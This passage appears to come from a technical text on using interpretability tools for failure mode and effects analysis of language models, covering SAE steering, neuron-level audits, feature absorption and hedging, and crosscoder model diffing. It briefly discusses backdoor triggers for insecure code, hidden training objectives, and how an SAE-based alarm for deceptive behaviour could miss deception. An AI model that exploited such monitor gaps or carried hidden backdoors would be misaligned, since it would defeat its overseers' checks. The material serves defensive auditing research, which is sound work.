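Changing a latent does not always have the effect its label suggests. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated some of Templeton and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3.1 with publicly available SAEs. They used steering, which strengthens or weakens a latent by a chosen coefficient while the model writes. They reproduced the basic result. Strengthening a coffee latent changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee.

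Other latents were more erratic. The original model gave baseball as its favourite sport. Steering with a tennis latent changed the answer to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A latent labelled as about coffee and health produced coffee at 5, "a simple cup of hot tea" at 6, and faulty syntax at 8. A latent for pigeons changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at every strength Ronge and colleagues tried. They also found that steering in early layers tended to make the output chaotic, while steering in late layers had little effect.

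They present these as examples and do not estimate how often steering fails. Each continuation is also a single random draw with a fixed seed, so a slight change in probabilities could turn "baseball" into "soccer" even if the tennis latent has nothing to do with soccer. This makes the result weaker evidence against the latent, but it is still a reason not to treat one corrected answer as proof of a cause. Steering with a loosely related latent can shift the output to a similar answer, which sometimes happens to be the correct one.

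This problem is more likely to affect the chess answer than the decimal case, because Lindsey and colleagues added activity that the prompt had not produced. Transluce used ablation, which only removes activity that was already there, and measured accuracy over many comparisons. Ablation can still mislead us about what a unit normally contributes, because of the damage it does.

The coffin in the title of Ronge and colleagues' paper comes from a layer 29 latent labelled "references to coffee", which also activates on "coffin". An analyst who trusted the label might record that the model confuses coffins with coffee. Ronge and colleagues gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral and suppressed the latent, and the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". So the latent activates on the letters "coff" and also promotes them in the output. The label was wrong,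 but Llama does not confuse coffins with coffee, and the SAE may have found a real feature of the network's spelling. Ronge and colleagues reasonably regard such cases as undermining the claim that SAEs find human concepts, but their intervention also prevented a false entry in the worksheet.

They found a similar problem with a latent labelled as being about exposure to hazards, which also activates on a photographer's exposure settings. Some labels were further off. One latent labelled as being about climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens, so an analyst who trusted that label would see an unexpected activation on almost every token.

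### Neurons as a parts list

The decimal case avoided SAE errors by using neurons. Late in 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay based partly on a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". By the audit's estimate, about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

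Cammarata also returned to the neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, long the standard example of polysemanticity. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed, V-shaped outline. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. If so, the activation on a car was not an error, and an analyst who listed it as a cat detector's false alarm would have been wrong about what the neuron detects.

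In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes another example from the essay, a neuron that mostly responded to the letters "pr" but also activated on encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. The mixture looked arbitrary until Cammarata decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr". In this case the analyst had misread the input, which was one of the possible explanations for the raccoon.

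But anyone who keeps searching for a description that covers every activation will run into the disjunction problem. The description "horse or cow at night" also removes all the false alarms. "V-shaped outline" is a better description because it makes predictions about new pictures, and some of those predictions could have failed. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

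In 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The model hasn't changed, so the rise comes from better tools, a different standard or both. Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing.

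Predicting when a neuron will activate is a stricter test, and Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), applied it to another Qwen model. A judge model read a written description of a neuron and predicted whether the neuron would activate in a given passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is encouraging, but random text is seldom close to the neuron's subject, so a description of a cat neuron could pass the test without showing how the neuron responds to raccoons.

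Tigges and colleagues also ablated the weakest 92% of neuron activations on each run, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. An analyst could therefore start with the strong activations, though a small average increase in loss may hide a large increase on rare inputs.

Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. *Returning to the Neuron Basis* also reports that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. This is a problem for FMEA, which normally considers one component failing at a time. An analyst could go through all 459,000 neurons in the smaller Llama 3.1 one by one and find that most have no visible effect on any fact when they fail. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda raised a related worry that a neuron for pointed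 objects could look harmless alone but still be part of a dangerous plan when it activates together with one for socks.

Tracing the paths between neurons may help with combinations. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a language model as sparsely as SAEs do, and built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons. With this method, researchers could look for something like the default refusal without first training a transcoder, and the graph would not need error terms for output that a transcoder fails to reproduce.

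Using neurons instead of SAE features would rule out one explanation for the raccoon, that the SAE merged two features or dropped what separates them. Retraining an SAE could no longer change the set of units being studied, although retraining the network still could. The analyst would still have to check the label and the test data, and find out whether later layers correct the error. The network might also compute with combinations of neurons, in which case an odd activation in one neuron may not be a fault.

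Even an accurate list of a model's parts might not lead an analyst to failures that nobody has noticed yet. Transluce started from a well-known wrong answer and worked back to the neurons, and Lindsey and colleagues started from answers the model had invented. FMEA works in the opposite direction, from each part to the harm it could do. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of decomposing whole models into components and towards work with nearer-term uses, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

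Shone and Dunlap's second paper comes closer to FMEA's direction. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and used the differences to help an auditor find behaviour that researchers had hidden in the fine-tuned model. The auditor could start from the parts without knowing the failure in advance, but had the advantage of an unaltered model for comparison. An analyst looking for faults from the original training would not have one.

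## A first-letter latent that stays silent on some words

Gemma 2 can identify S as the first letter of "short", but in one SAE trained on its activations, the latent that appears to detect S-words does not activate on "short". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) traced this gap to the SAE and found similar gaps in all of the several hundred SAEs it tested. This error is the opposite of the raccoon example, in which a latent activated when it should have been silent. An analyst could just as easily record it as a fault in the network.

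### Where the letter went

First letters make a convenient test because a word's spelling gives the correct answer. Chanin and colleagues gave the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 a few worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. They recorded the model's activations on the new word and trained linear probes to predict its first letter from those activations, keeping 20% of the words for testing.

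They then ran the same activations through Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, using the versions with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder weights were closest to the probe's direction. No SAE performed as well as the probes. The S latent in one layer 3 SAE, number 6510, had an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines precision (the share of a latent's activations that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases it detects).

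On "short", latent 6510 was silent and latent 1085, which activates on variants of that word, was active. The direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 activated about five times as strongly as 6510 normally does, so it added about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction as 6510 usually would.

To find out whether Gemma used that contribution, Chanin and colleagues ablated each latent one at a time, adding the SAE's residual back in so that inserting the SAE would not change the output. They measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. When they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and ablated only what was left, the effect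 disappeared. Gemma was therefore relying on the S component inside the "short" latent.

This is called absorption, and the criteria for counting it are strict. The main latent for a letter must not activate at all on a word that the probe classifies correctly. Ablation must also show that one other latent has the largest effect, by at least 1.0 over the next, and that latent's direction must overlap with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of words that meet these criteria divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. For example, if the probe recognises 1,000 S-words and the S latent is silent on 300 of them, of which 120 meet the other criteria, the rate is 12%. The other 180 misses do not count, even if two latents together represent the missing letter, so the true rate is probably higher.

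The rate rose with larger dictionaries and with lower L0. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) measured a rate of 49% for a standard SAE with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40 on layer 12 of the same model.

Latents can also split a letter without causing this problem. Another Gemma Scope SAE has one latent for lowercase l and one for capital L. Together they cover the letter, and an analyst can describe both accurately. But nobody would guess from the words that activate latent 6510 that "short" was an exception.

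### Why training rewards the gap

Let $p$ be the network's direction for "starts with S" and $c$ its direction for the word "short". Both are unit vectors, and they are perpendicular. The activation for most S-words contains $p$ without $c$, while the activation for "short" is $p + c$. An SAE with a separate latent for each direction reconstructs "short" by activating both at strength 1, so the activity penalty is $2\lambda$.

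Now suppose the second latent has the direction $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$, which also has length 1. At strength $\sqrt{2}$, it reconstructs "short" on its own:

$$\sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{p + c}{\sqrt{2}} = p + c$$

The error is zero in both cases, but the penalty has fallen from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. To get this saving, the SAE has to keep the S latent silent on "short", since otherwise the reconstruction would contain $p$ twice. Encoder weights of $p - c$ do this. They give 1 on an ordinary S-word and 0 on "short":

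$$(p - c) \cdot p = 1, \qquad (p - c) \cdot (p + c) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

Both latents now differ from what their labels suggest:

| Label | Activates on | Adds to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| starts with S | S-words except "short" | the S direction |
| short | "short" | the S direction and the "short" direction |

The incentive is even greater when the specific feature is strong. If $c$ has a strength of 8, the penalty is 9 with separate latents and $\sqrt{65}$, or about 8.06, with a merged latent, so merging means the letter adds only 0.06 to the penalty instead of 1. The merged direction would then have a cosine of 0.12 with $p$. This happens to equal the figure for latent 1085, although the real probe's direction may not be exactly $p$.

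*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result for directions of fixed length and any strengths. A top-k SAE has a similar incentive, because using one latent for "short" instead of two frees one of the k places for another latent.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with four synthetic features. The SAE learned all four correctly when they occurred independently. But when the second feature could occur only alongside the first, as "short" occurs only with S, the latent for the first feature did not activate when the second was present.

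Absorption can also be partial. When the researchers varied the first feature's strength, its latent activated at 0.22 instead of 1 when both features were present at full strength, and did not activate when the first feature's strength fell to 0.75. A weak activation on a word that starts with S therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network has low confidence about the letter.

### Latents that activate on too much

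A latent can activate falsely because the dictionary has too few latents. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that when a dictionary has no latent for a feature, training mixes part of that feature into the latents for other features that tend to occur with it. They call this hedging.

Suppose an SAE has a "cat" latent but no room for "whiskers", which the network represents along a perpendicular direction. Of 100 pictures, 60 show a cat with its whiskers out of view, 20 show a cat with visible whiskers, and 20 show a raccoon with visible whiskers. Each feature has strength 1 when present, and the latent's activation is the picture's projection onto the latent's direction. If that direction is exactly "cat", the SAE misses the whiskers 40 times, for a total squared error of 40. If the direction tilts towards "whiskers" by an angle $\theta$, the error is

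$$60\sin^2\theta + 20(1 - \sin 2\theta) + 20\cos^2\theta$$

This has a minimum of about 31.7 at 22.5 degrees. The "cat" latent now activates at 0.38 on every raccoon because this reduces the reconstruction error. The network has represented the whiskers correctly and hasn't confused the two animals.

An activity penalty discourages the tilt because activating on raccoons adds to the loss. In *Feature Hedging*'s toy models, a strong enough penalty removed the mixing when two features were loosely correlated. It did not help when one feature always came with the other, or when the features tended to exclude each other. In the last case, the latent picked up a negative amount of the missing feature.

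To look for hedging in Gemma 2, the researchers added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued the training. They then measured how much the old latents' directions had shifted along the new ones, compared with random directions. The shift was much greater in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present at 65,536. In one case they added a single latent, which came to track style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this new direction tracked "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link to style sheets. A larger dictionary therefore reduces hedging, but it also creates more opportunities for absorption.

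Setting L0 too low causes similar mixing, even when the dictionary has a latent for every feature. *Sparse but Wrong* uses a toy model with 50 features, of which 11 are present on average. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a lower mean squared error than the correct dictionary (2.73 versus 4.88), even though every one of its latents was a mixture of features. An SAE with an L0 of 18, which was too high, also mixed features but kept many correct latents. In a smaller model with two features present on average, an L0 of 1.8 was low enough to spoil a dictionary that started out correct.

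Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real language model, so the evidence there is indirect. If latents share mixed-in features, their directions should be less perpendicular to each other. In SAEs trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, the average overlap between directions rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents also performed best at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and the one with the silent S latent has an L0 of 59. The overlap measure is better for ruling out bad L0s than for finding the best one, because some of its curves are nearly flat over a wide range. A single L0 may also be too low for some latents and too high for others.

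The first-letter results seem to conflict with the whiskers example. Chanin and colleagues found that letter latents in low-L0 SAEs had high precision and low recall, so they made few false activations but missed many words. High-L0 SAEs showed the reverse. This may be because Gemma Scope's latents output zero below a threshold. In the whiskers example, a threshold of 0.5 would stop the "cat" latent from activating on raccoons, but its direction would still be wrong and distort the reconstruction.

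An analyst might therefore ignore weak activations. The post *Broken Latents* describes toy SAEs in which a latent activates strongly on its own feature and weakly when only a correlated feature is present. Penalising the weak activations fixed most of these SAEs, but the method did not work well on real language models. The post suggests that strong and weak activations may overlap in real models, so no obvious threshold would separate them.

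### How the error gets into the worksheet

An analyst who trusts the label on latent 6510 could fill in an entire worksheet row for "fails to detect S". It would be wrong almost everywhere:

| Column | Analyst's entry | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Detects words that start with S | The latent detects most S-words, with exceptions |
| Failure mode | No activation on "short" | True of the latent |
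| Cause | Too few examples of "short" in the network's training | The SAE's training favours fewer active latents |
| Local effect | Layer 3 does not represent the letter | The probe reads S from the same activation |
| End effect | Gemma gets the first letter of "short" wrong | Gemma gets it right, using the S direction inside latent 1085 |

The probe reads layer 3 directly, without the SAE, so it would have failed if the letter had been missing there. Its success rules out the local effect, and the model's correct answer rules out the end effect. Retraining Gemma on more sentences containing "short" would waste effort, and latent 6510 might well stay silent afterwards.

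The comparison can also reveal false activations. If a probe trained on labelled pictures correctly predicts "raccoon" from the activation that triggered the "cat" latent, the analyst should not conclude that this layer has confused the animals. If the probe also predicts "cat", it is more plausible that the network made the error.

Absorption also makes a latent unreliable for correcting a model's answers. Chanin and colleagues tried to change Gemma's answer by switching off the latent for a word's true first letter and switching on the latent for another letter. The best SAEs shifted the answers substantially on average, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. They did not establish that absorption caused each failure, but it would have this effect, because switching off latent 6510 can't remove first-letter information that latent 1085 supplies for a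 word starting with S.

A silent latent would be a failure if a company used it as an alarm for deceptive behaviour. A gap like the one at "short" could let deception pass unnoticed, even if the model represented it clearly. The company's worksheet should therefore cover the alarm as well as the model, and the row for this failure would list the alarm as the faulty item. The company might do better to replace the latent with a probe.

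### Limits of the probe test

A probe can only check a concept that somebody has already thought of and has labelled examples for. A word's first letter can be read from its spelling, but there is no similarly simple way to label which sentences are deceptive. This is a serious limitation for FMEA, which is supposed to find failures that nobody has noticed yet. An analyst with thousands of latents could train probes for a few of the more important ones, but the gaps in the rest would remain hidden.

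A probe may also detect information that the network never uses. If latent 6510 were silent and the probe succeeded, but removing the S direction left Gemma's answer unchanged, the dictionary would still have missed something in the activation. However, the analyst could infer very little about Gemma's behaviour from the latent's silence. The ablation of latent 1085 matters because it meets Harding's requirement that the network use the information.

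That ablation test stops working at around layer 18, where Gemma copies the first letter from the word to the position where it will write the answer. After that, changing the activation on the word has little effect, so Chanin and colleagues measured absorption only up to layer 17. They expect absorption to continue in later layers. They suggest a variant that drops ablation and measures how much of the probe's direction each latent contributes. This variant works in any layer but doesn't show that the model uses the latent.

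A failed probe is harder to interpret than a successful one. The layer may lack the information or encode it in a form that a linear classifier can't read, or the probe may have been trained on too few examples. The absorption rate avoids this ambiguity by counting only words that the probe gets right, but an analyst investigating a real error may have to explain a word that the probe gets wrong.

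### How well the remedies work

Matryoshka SAEs are the best-tested remedy. Bussmann and colleagues trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents in which the first 2,048 also had to reconstruct each activation on their own, as did the first 6,144 and two larger groups. If the smallest group contains the S latent but no "short" latent, its reconstruction of "short" loses the first letter when the S latent is silent. The resulting error pushes training to keep the S latent active.

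With an L0 of 40, this reduced absorption from 49% to 5%. Explained variance fell from 72% to 70%, and training took about 50% longer. An analyst who chose between the two SAEs by explained variance would have picked the one with almost ten times as much absorption.

Later work supports the improvement. *Tree SAE* (2026) finds that Matryoshka SAEs and its own tree-structured design have much less absorption than top-k SAEs, while a design based on matching pursuit has more. Jin and colleagues compared four methods at an L0 of 100. BatchTopK is a top-k SAE that applies its limit on average across many tokens, and the other three build on it. OrtSAE penalises latents for having similar directions. C²R penalises similar latents according to how active they are across a batch, which discourages spreading one feature over two latents.

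| Method | Gemma 2 (2B) | Llama 3 (8B) | Qwen3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 19.1% | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 9.8% | 0.3% |
| C²R | 6.6% | 4.1% | 0.2% |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 3.5% | 0.3% |

The Gemma figures are averages over five training runs. Jin and colleagues prefer C²R because Matryoshka reconstructions change the model's predictions more. But on Gemma, C²R scored 0.963 and Matryoshka 0.960, on a scale where 1 means no change. Matryoshka's lower absorption is probably worth that difference to an analyst worried about silent latents. The standard method's absorption rate varied more than 20-fold between models, so a rate measured on one model doesn't reliably predict the rate on another.

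According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models use Matryoshka training. But the small inner groups of latents are in effect narrow SAEs, which are prone to hedging. In *Broken Latents*' toy model, even an SAE with a single latent did not learn a clean general feature. The latent mixed the general feature with the two specific ones that depended on it.

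*Feature Hedging* proposes giving the inner groups less weight in the loss. Absorption puts a negative amount of "short" into the S latent's encoder and hedging puts in a positive amount, so the two can cancel with the right weight. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents. On Gemma 2, making each group's weight 0.75 times that of the next larger one improved several benchmark scores over both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs. But absorption and hedging both remained, because one set of weights can't balance every feature.

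The absorption rate counts only words on which the main latent is silent, so it does not measure hedging. A Matryoshka SAE could score close to zero on it and still have a "cat" latent that activates on raccoons.

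## Concepts wrongly credited to chat fine-tuning

The activity penalty that hides the S in "short" can also distort a comparison between two models. Developers usually train a base model to predict text and then fine-tune it on further examples, for instance to make a chat model. A safety reviewer wants to know which concepts the fine-tuning added, because any hazards they bring belong in the worksheet. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found 3,176 latents that seemed to exist only in the chat version of Gemma 2, but about two-thirds of them also described the base model.

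### One dictionary for two models

The latents came from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A crosscoder reads both models' activations on the same token and learns one dictionary for the two. Each latent has a single activation, $f_j$, but two directions, one for each model's reconstruction:

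$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

In an ordinary SAE every direction has length 1, but here the lengths can vary. If a latent is no use for reconstructing the base model, training should shrink its base direction towards zero. The decoder-norm measure compares the two lengths:

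$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

A latent scores 1 if its base direction has zero length, 0 if its chat direction has zero length, and 0.5 if the two are equally long. Minder and colleagues called a latent chat-only if it scored 0.9 or above, meaning its base direction was at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. They called latents between 0.4 and 0.6 shared, and those at 0.1 or below base-only.

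### How the penalty empties the base direction

If a latent's base direction has length zero, the crosscoder doesn't use that latent to reconstruct the base model's activations, but the base model may still have the concept.

The original crosscoder has an activity penalty, usually called an L1 penalty, that multiplies each latent's activation by the sum of the lengths of its base and chat directions. If a latent has a chat direction of length 1 and no base direction, adding a base direction of length 0.1 raises this sum from 1 to 1.1. An ordinary SAE trained on the two models' activations joined end to end would penalise the length of the joined direction, which rises only from 1 to about 1.005. The crosscoder's penalty therefore pushes short directions to zero much harder, which is useful if the base model lacks the concept.

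If the base model has a weak version of a concept, the penalty can reduce its contribution to zero, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. In the toy raccoon example, the penalty lowered each active latent by 0.5. If the chat model has a concept at strength 2 and the base model has it at strength 0.5, the same penalty reduces the two contributions to 1.5 and 0, so the latent scores 1 and looks chat-only. The base model's activation still contains the 0.5, but the crosscoder leaves it in the residual.

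In latent decoupling, a chat-only latent represents a concept in the chat model while other latents reconstruct the same concept in the base model. Suppose both models have a concept at strength 3. One shared latent with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that always activate together have a penalty of 3 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 6. The reconstructions are also identical, so the loss does not favor the shared latent.

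Decoupling can even reduce the number of latents the dictionary needs. If the two models use a concept together in some contexts and separately in others, an accurate description needs three latents: one shared, one chat-only and one base-only. Two latents, one per model, give the same L1 loss. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents mostly activated in different contexts, so the models seem to encode some concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts.

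### Latent Scaling, step by step

Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling to detect both problems. It measures how much of the latent's chat direction is present in the base model's activations, without using the base direction.

The analyst first finds the multiple $\beta$ of the latent's contribution that comes closest to the base model's activations over many tokens, by least squares. If $d$ is the chat direction, rescaled to length 1, and $h_i$ is the activation on token $i$, the answer is

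$$\beta^{\text{base}} = \frac{\sum_i f_i\,(d \cdot h_i^{\text{base}})}{\sum_i f_i^2}$$

The next step is to calculate $\beta^{\text{chat}}$ the same way from the chat model's activations and take the ratio $\nu = \beta^{\text{base}} / \beta^{\text{chat}}$. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it to the same degree. Dividing helps because features overlap, which can put $\beta^{\text{base}}$ somewhat above zero even for a chat-specific latent.

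Two further ratios show whether the base model's share is in the crosscoder's reconstruction or in its error. The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's reconstructions in place of each model's activations, and a high value indicates decoupling. The error ratio uses the residuals, with the latent's own contribution added back in, and a high value indicates complete shrinkage.

Consider a chat-only latent on three tokens, with its base direction at zero. The last four columns give the amount along $d$.

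| Token | Latent's activation | Chat activation | Base activation | Base reconstruction | Base residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The squared activations sum to 1 + 9 + 0 = 10. For the chat model, $\beta$ is (1 × 1 + 3 × 3)/10 = 1, and for the base model it is (1 × 1 + 3 × 2)/10 = 0.7, so $\nu$ is 0.7. If this latent alone accounts for the chat model's activity along $d$, the reconstruction ratio is (3 × 2)/10 = 0.6 and the error ratio is (1 × 1)/10 = 0.1. The concept is therefore mostly present in the base model, and the main problem is decoupling.

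Token 3 doesn't affect any of these figures because the latent is inactive there, even though the base model uses the direction strongly. Latent Scaling tests whether the base model has the concept on tokens where the latent activates, so it can miss a concept that the base model has only on other tokens.

### What survived in Gemma 2

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, using web text and chat transcripts. Each had 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100. One used the L1 penalty and the other used BatchTopK, which doesn't penalise length directly. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents, and a decoupled pair counts as two towards that limit while a shared latent counts as one.

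They counted a chat-only latent as false if $\nu$ was above 0.6. They also compared Llama models before and after chat tuning, a Gemma chat model before and after medical training, and a small reasoning model before and after further reinforcement learning:

| Fine-tuned model | False latents, L1 | False latents, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 chat (2B) | 2,132 of 3,176 (67%) | 1 of 134 (1%) |
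| Llama 3.1 chat (8B) | 1,210 of 2,442 (50%) | 13 of 97 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 chat (1B) | 1,071 of 1,844 (58%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Medical Gemma (2B) | 235 of 246 (96%) | None listed |
| Reasoning Qwen (1.5B) | 58 of 59 (98%) | None listed |

In Gemma 2, 1,044 of the L1 latents survived the cut-off of 0.6, still many more than BatchTopK's 133, but that cut-off is lenient. With a cut-off of 0.2, Minder and colleagues counted 13 specific latents in the L1 crosscoder and 301 in the BatchTopK one. At least 167 of those 301 were missing from BatchTopK's chat-only list, so the decoder-norm measure can also miss concepts that belong on it.

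Explained variance would not have revealed the problem, since it looked acceptable for both the L1 crosscoder (about 84%) and BatchTopK (88%). A better warning sign was that the false latents were harder to interpret. Descriptions of the L1 latents written by a language model were worse at predicting activations for the latents most affected by shrinkage and decoupling.

A causal test led to the same conclusion about the decoder-norm measure. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation, added the chat contributions of selected latents, and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. They then measured the KL divergence, which is how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from the chat model's own. If the selected latents contain what fine-tuning changed, adding their contributions should reduce this divergence.

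The 3,176 latents with the highest decoder-norm scores in each crosscoder were split into a higher and a lower half. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the higher half reduced the divergence by 50% near the start of a response, and the lower half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher half reduced it no more than the lower half, and sometimes less. When the same L1 latents were ranked by Latent Scaling instead, the top-ranked half did nearly as well as BatchTopK's higher half. The L1 crosscoder had therefore captured real differences between the models, but the decoder-norm scores didn't show which latents represented them.

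Adding every latent from either crosscoder reduced the divergence by 59% over full responses. The residuals accounted for at least as much, so even an accurate list of chat-only latents would miss much of what fine-tuning changed.

### Refusals and false information

The surviving BatchTopK latents include several that seem specific to a chat assistant. One activates strongly on a question about how to build a bomb but not on a hostile remark about French people. Another does the reverse and seems to respond to stereotypes. Others activate when a user states something false, asks about Gemma's own feelings, or needs information the model can't have. The last of these activates on a question about the current gold price but not on one about what determines it.

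Minder and colleagues steered the chat model with each of the two refusal latents separately while it answered "How do I make cheese?". With the first, the model said it couldn't provide instructions for making cheese at home, and cited safety precautions. With the second, it warned about harmful stereotypes. Both times it then discussed cheese-making anyway. The different refusals are good evidence that the latents have separate effects, but one harmless prompt can't show how much either contributes to ordinary refusals.

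About 40% of the chat-only latents activate mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at only these positions brought the output about as close to the chat model's as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents did. A reviewer who looked only at ordinary words could miss much of what chat tuning had changed.

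Latents are also chat-specific to different degrees. The stricter test for a chat-specific latent allowed any reconstruction ratio below 0.5, and the ratios were 0.22 for the bomb latent, 0.33 for the false-information latent and 0.43 for the personal-questions latent. The crosscoder can't distinguish a concept the model learned in chat tuning from an old one that now activates in different contexts, and the false-information latent could be either.

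### Fewer false entries and more missed changes

Later work has largely accepted the diagnosis. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses BatchTopK because L1 artefacts can make shared features look specific to one model. However, *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) still uses an L1 penalty, combined with a top-k limit. It uses thresholds to sort latents into base-only, shared and aligned-only, so some of its aligned-only latents could be artefacts of the same kind.

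Dictionary size can create another false difference. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues noticed that latents exclusive to one model activate more often and mix more concepts than shared ones. At least part of the difference in frequency can come from concepts competing for a limited number of latents, rather than from fine-tuning adding unusually broad concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a toy model in which this difference appeared with 1,024 latents for 700 known factors and disappeared with 4,096 latents for 450.

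BatchTopK has its own bias towards shared latents. A shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model lowers it by 1.2 in total, so it takes priority over a chat-only latent that lowers it by 1.0 in one model. Minder and colleagues tried giving each model a separate limit on active latents. This produced more chat-only latents and more decoupling, but no increase in latents truly specific to the chat model.

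The bias matters most when fine-tuning changes the model only a little. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* that crosscoders, including those with BatchTopK, miss small and rare changes because these contribute little to the reconstruction error. If so, BatchTopK's empty lists for the medical and reasoning models don't show that training added nothing. Kassem and colleagues reserved most of the dictionary for differences and added a loss term for the gap between the two models' activations. They tested this on ten models with known changes, such as implanted false facts, and in every setting found latents that strengthened or weakened the new behaviour.

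In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserve some latents for each model and fix those latents' directions in the other model at zero. In a toy model with known concepts, this recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model but usually produced more false positives. They consider this worthwhile for a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than flagging too many. But the design forces every reserved latent to score exactly 0 or 1 on the decoder-norm measure, so the score can't show whether a latent's concept is really exclusive to one model. They therefore used a separate test. They translated a latent's direction into the other model with a linear map, steered both models, and had a language model judge how similar the resulting behaviour was.

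Some methods measure the difference between the two models more directly. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) planted a trigger for insecure code in a small model. An SAE trained on activation differences isolated the trigger, while an L1 crosscoder almost completely failed to do so. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' next-token scores, and detected hidden training objectives in harder cases where an earlier method had failed. It avoids shrinkage and decoupling because it doesn't use a learned dictionary, but a difference in the output doesn't show which part of the network is responsible.

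### Hazards that fine-tuning did not introduce

Suppose a reviewer fills in a worksheet with one row for each of the 3,176 latents and enters "introduced by chat fine-tuning" as the cause in every row. By the $\nu$ test, that cause is wrong in 2,132 rows. If one of those latents represents a real hazard, a developer might change the chat data and fine-tune again from the same base model, which would still contain the concept. Other products built on that base model could have the hazard too, but people relying on the worksheet would have no reason to check them.

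Deleting all 2,132 rows would also be a mistake. In the shrinkage example, the concept was four times as strong in the chat model as in the base model. Fine-tuning didn't create it, but a fourfold increase in a dangerous concept deserves a row that lists the cause as "amplified by fine-tuning". An old concept that activates in new contexts may also deserve a row, and a list restricted to new concepts could easily omit it.

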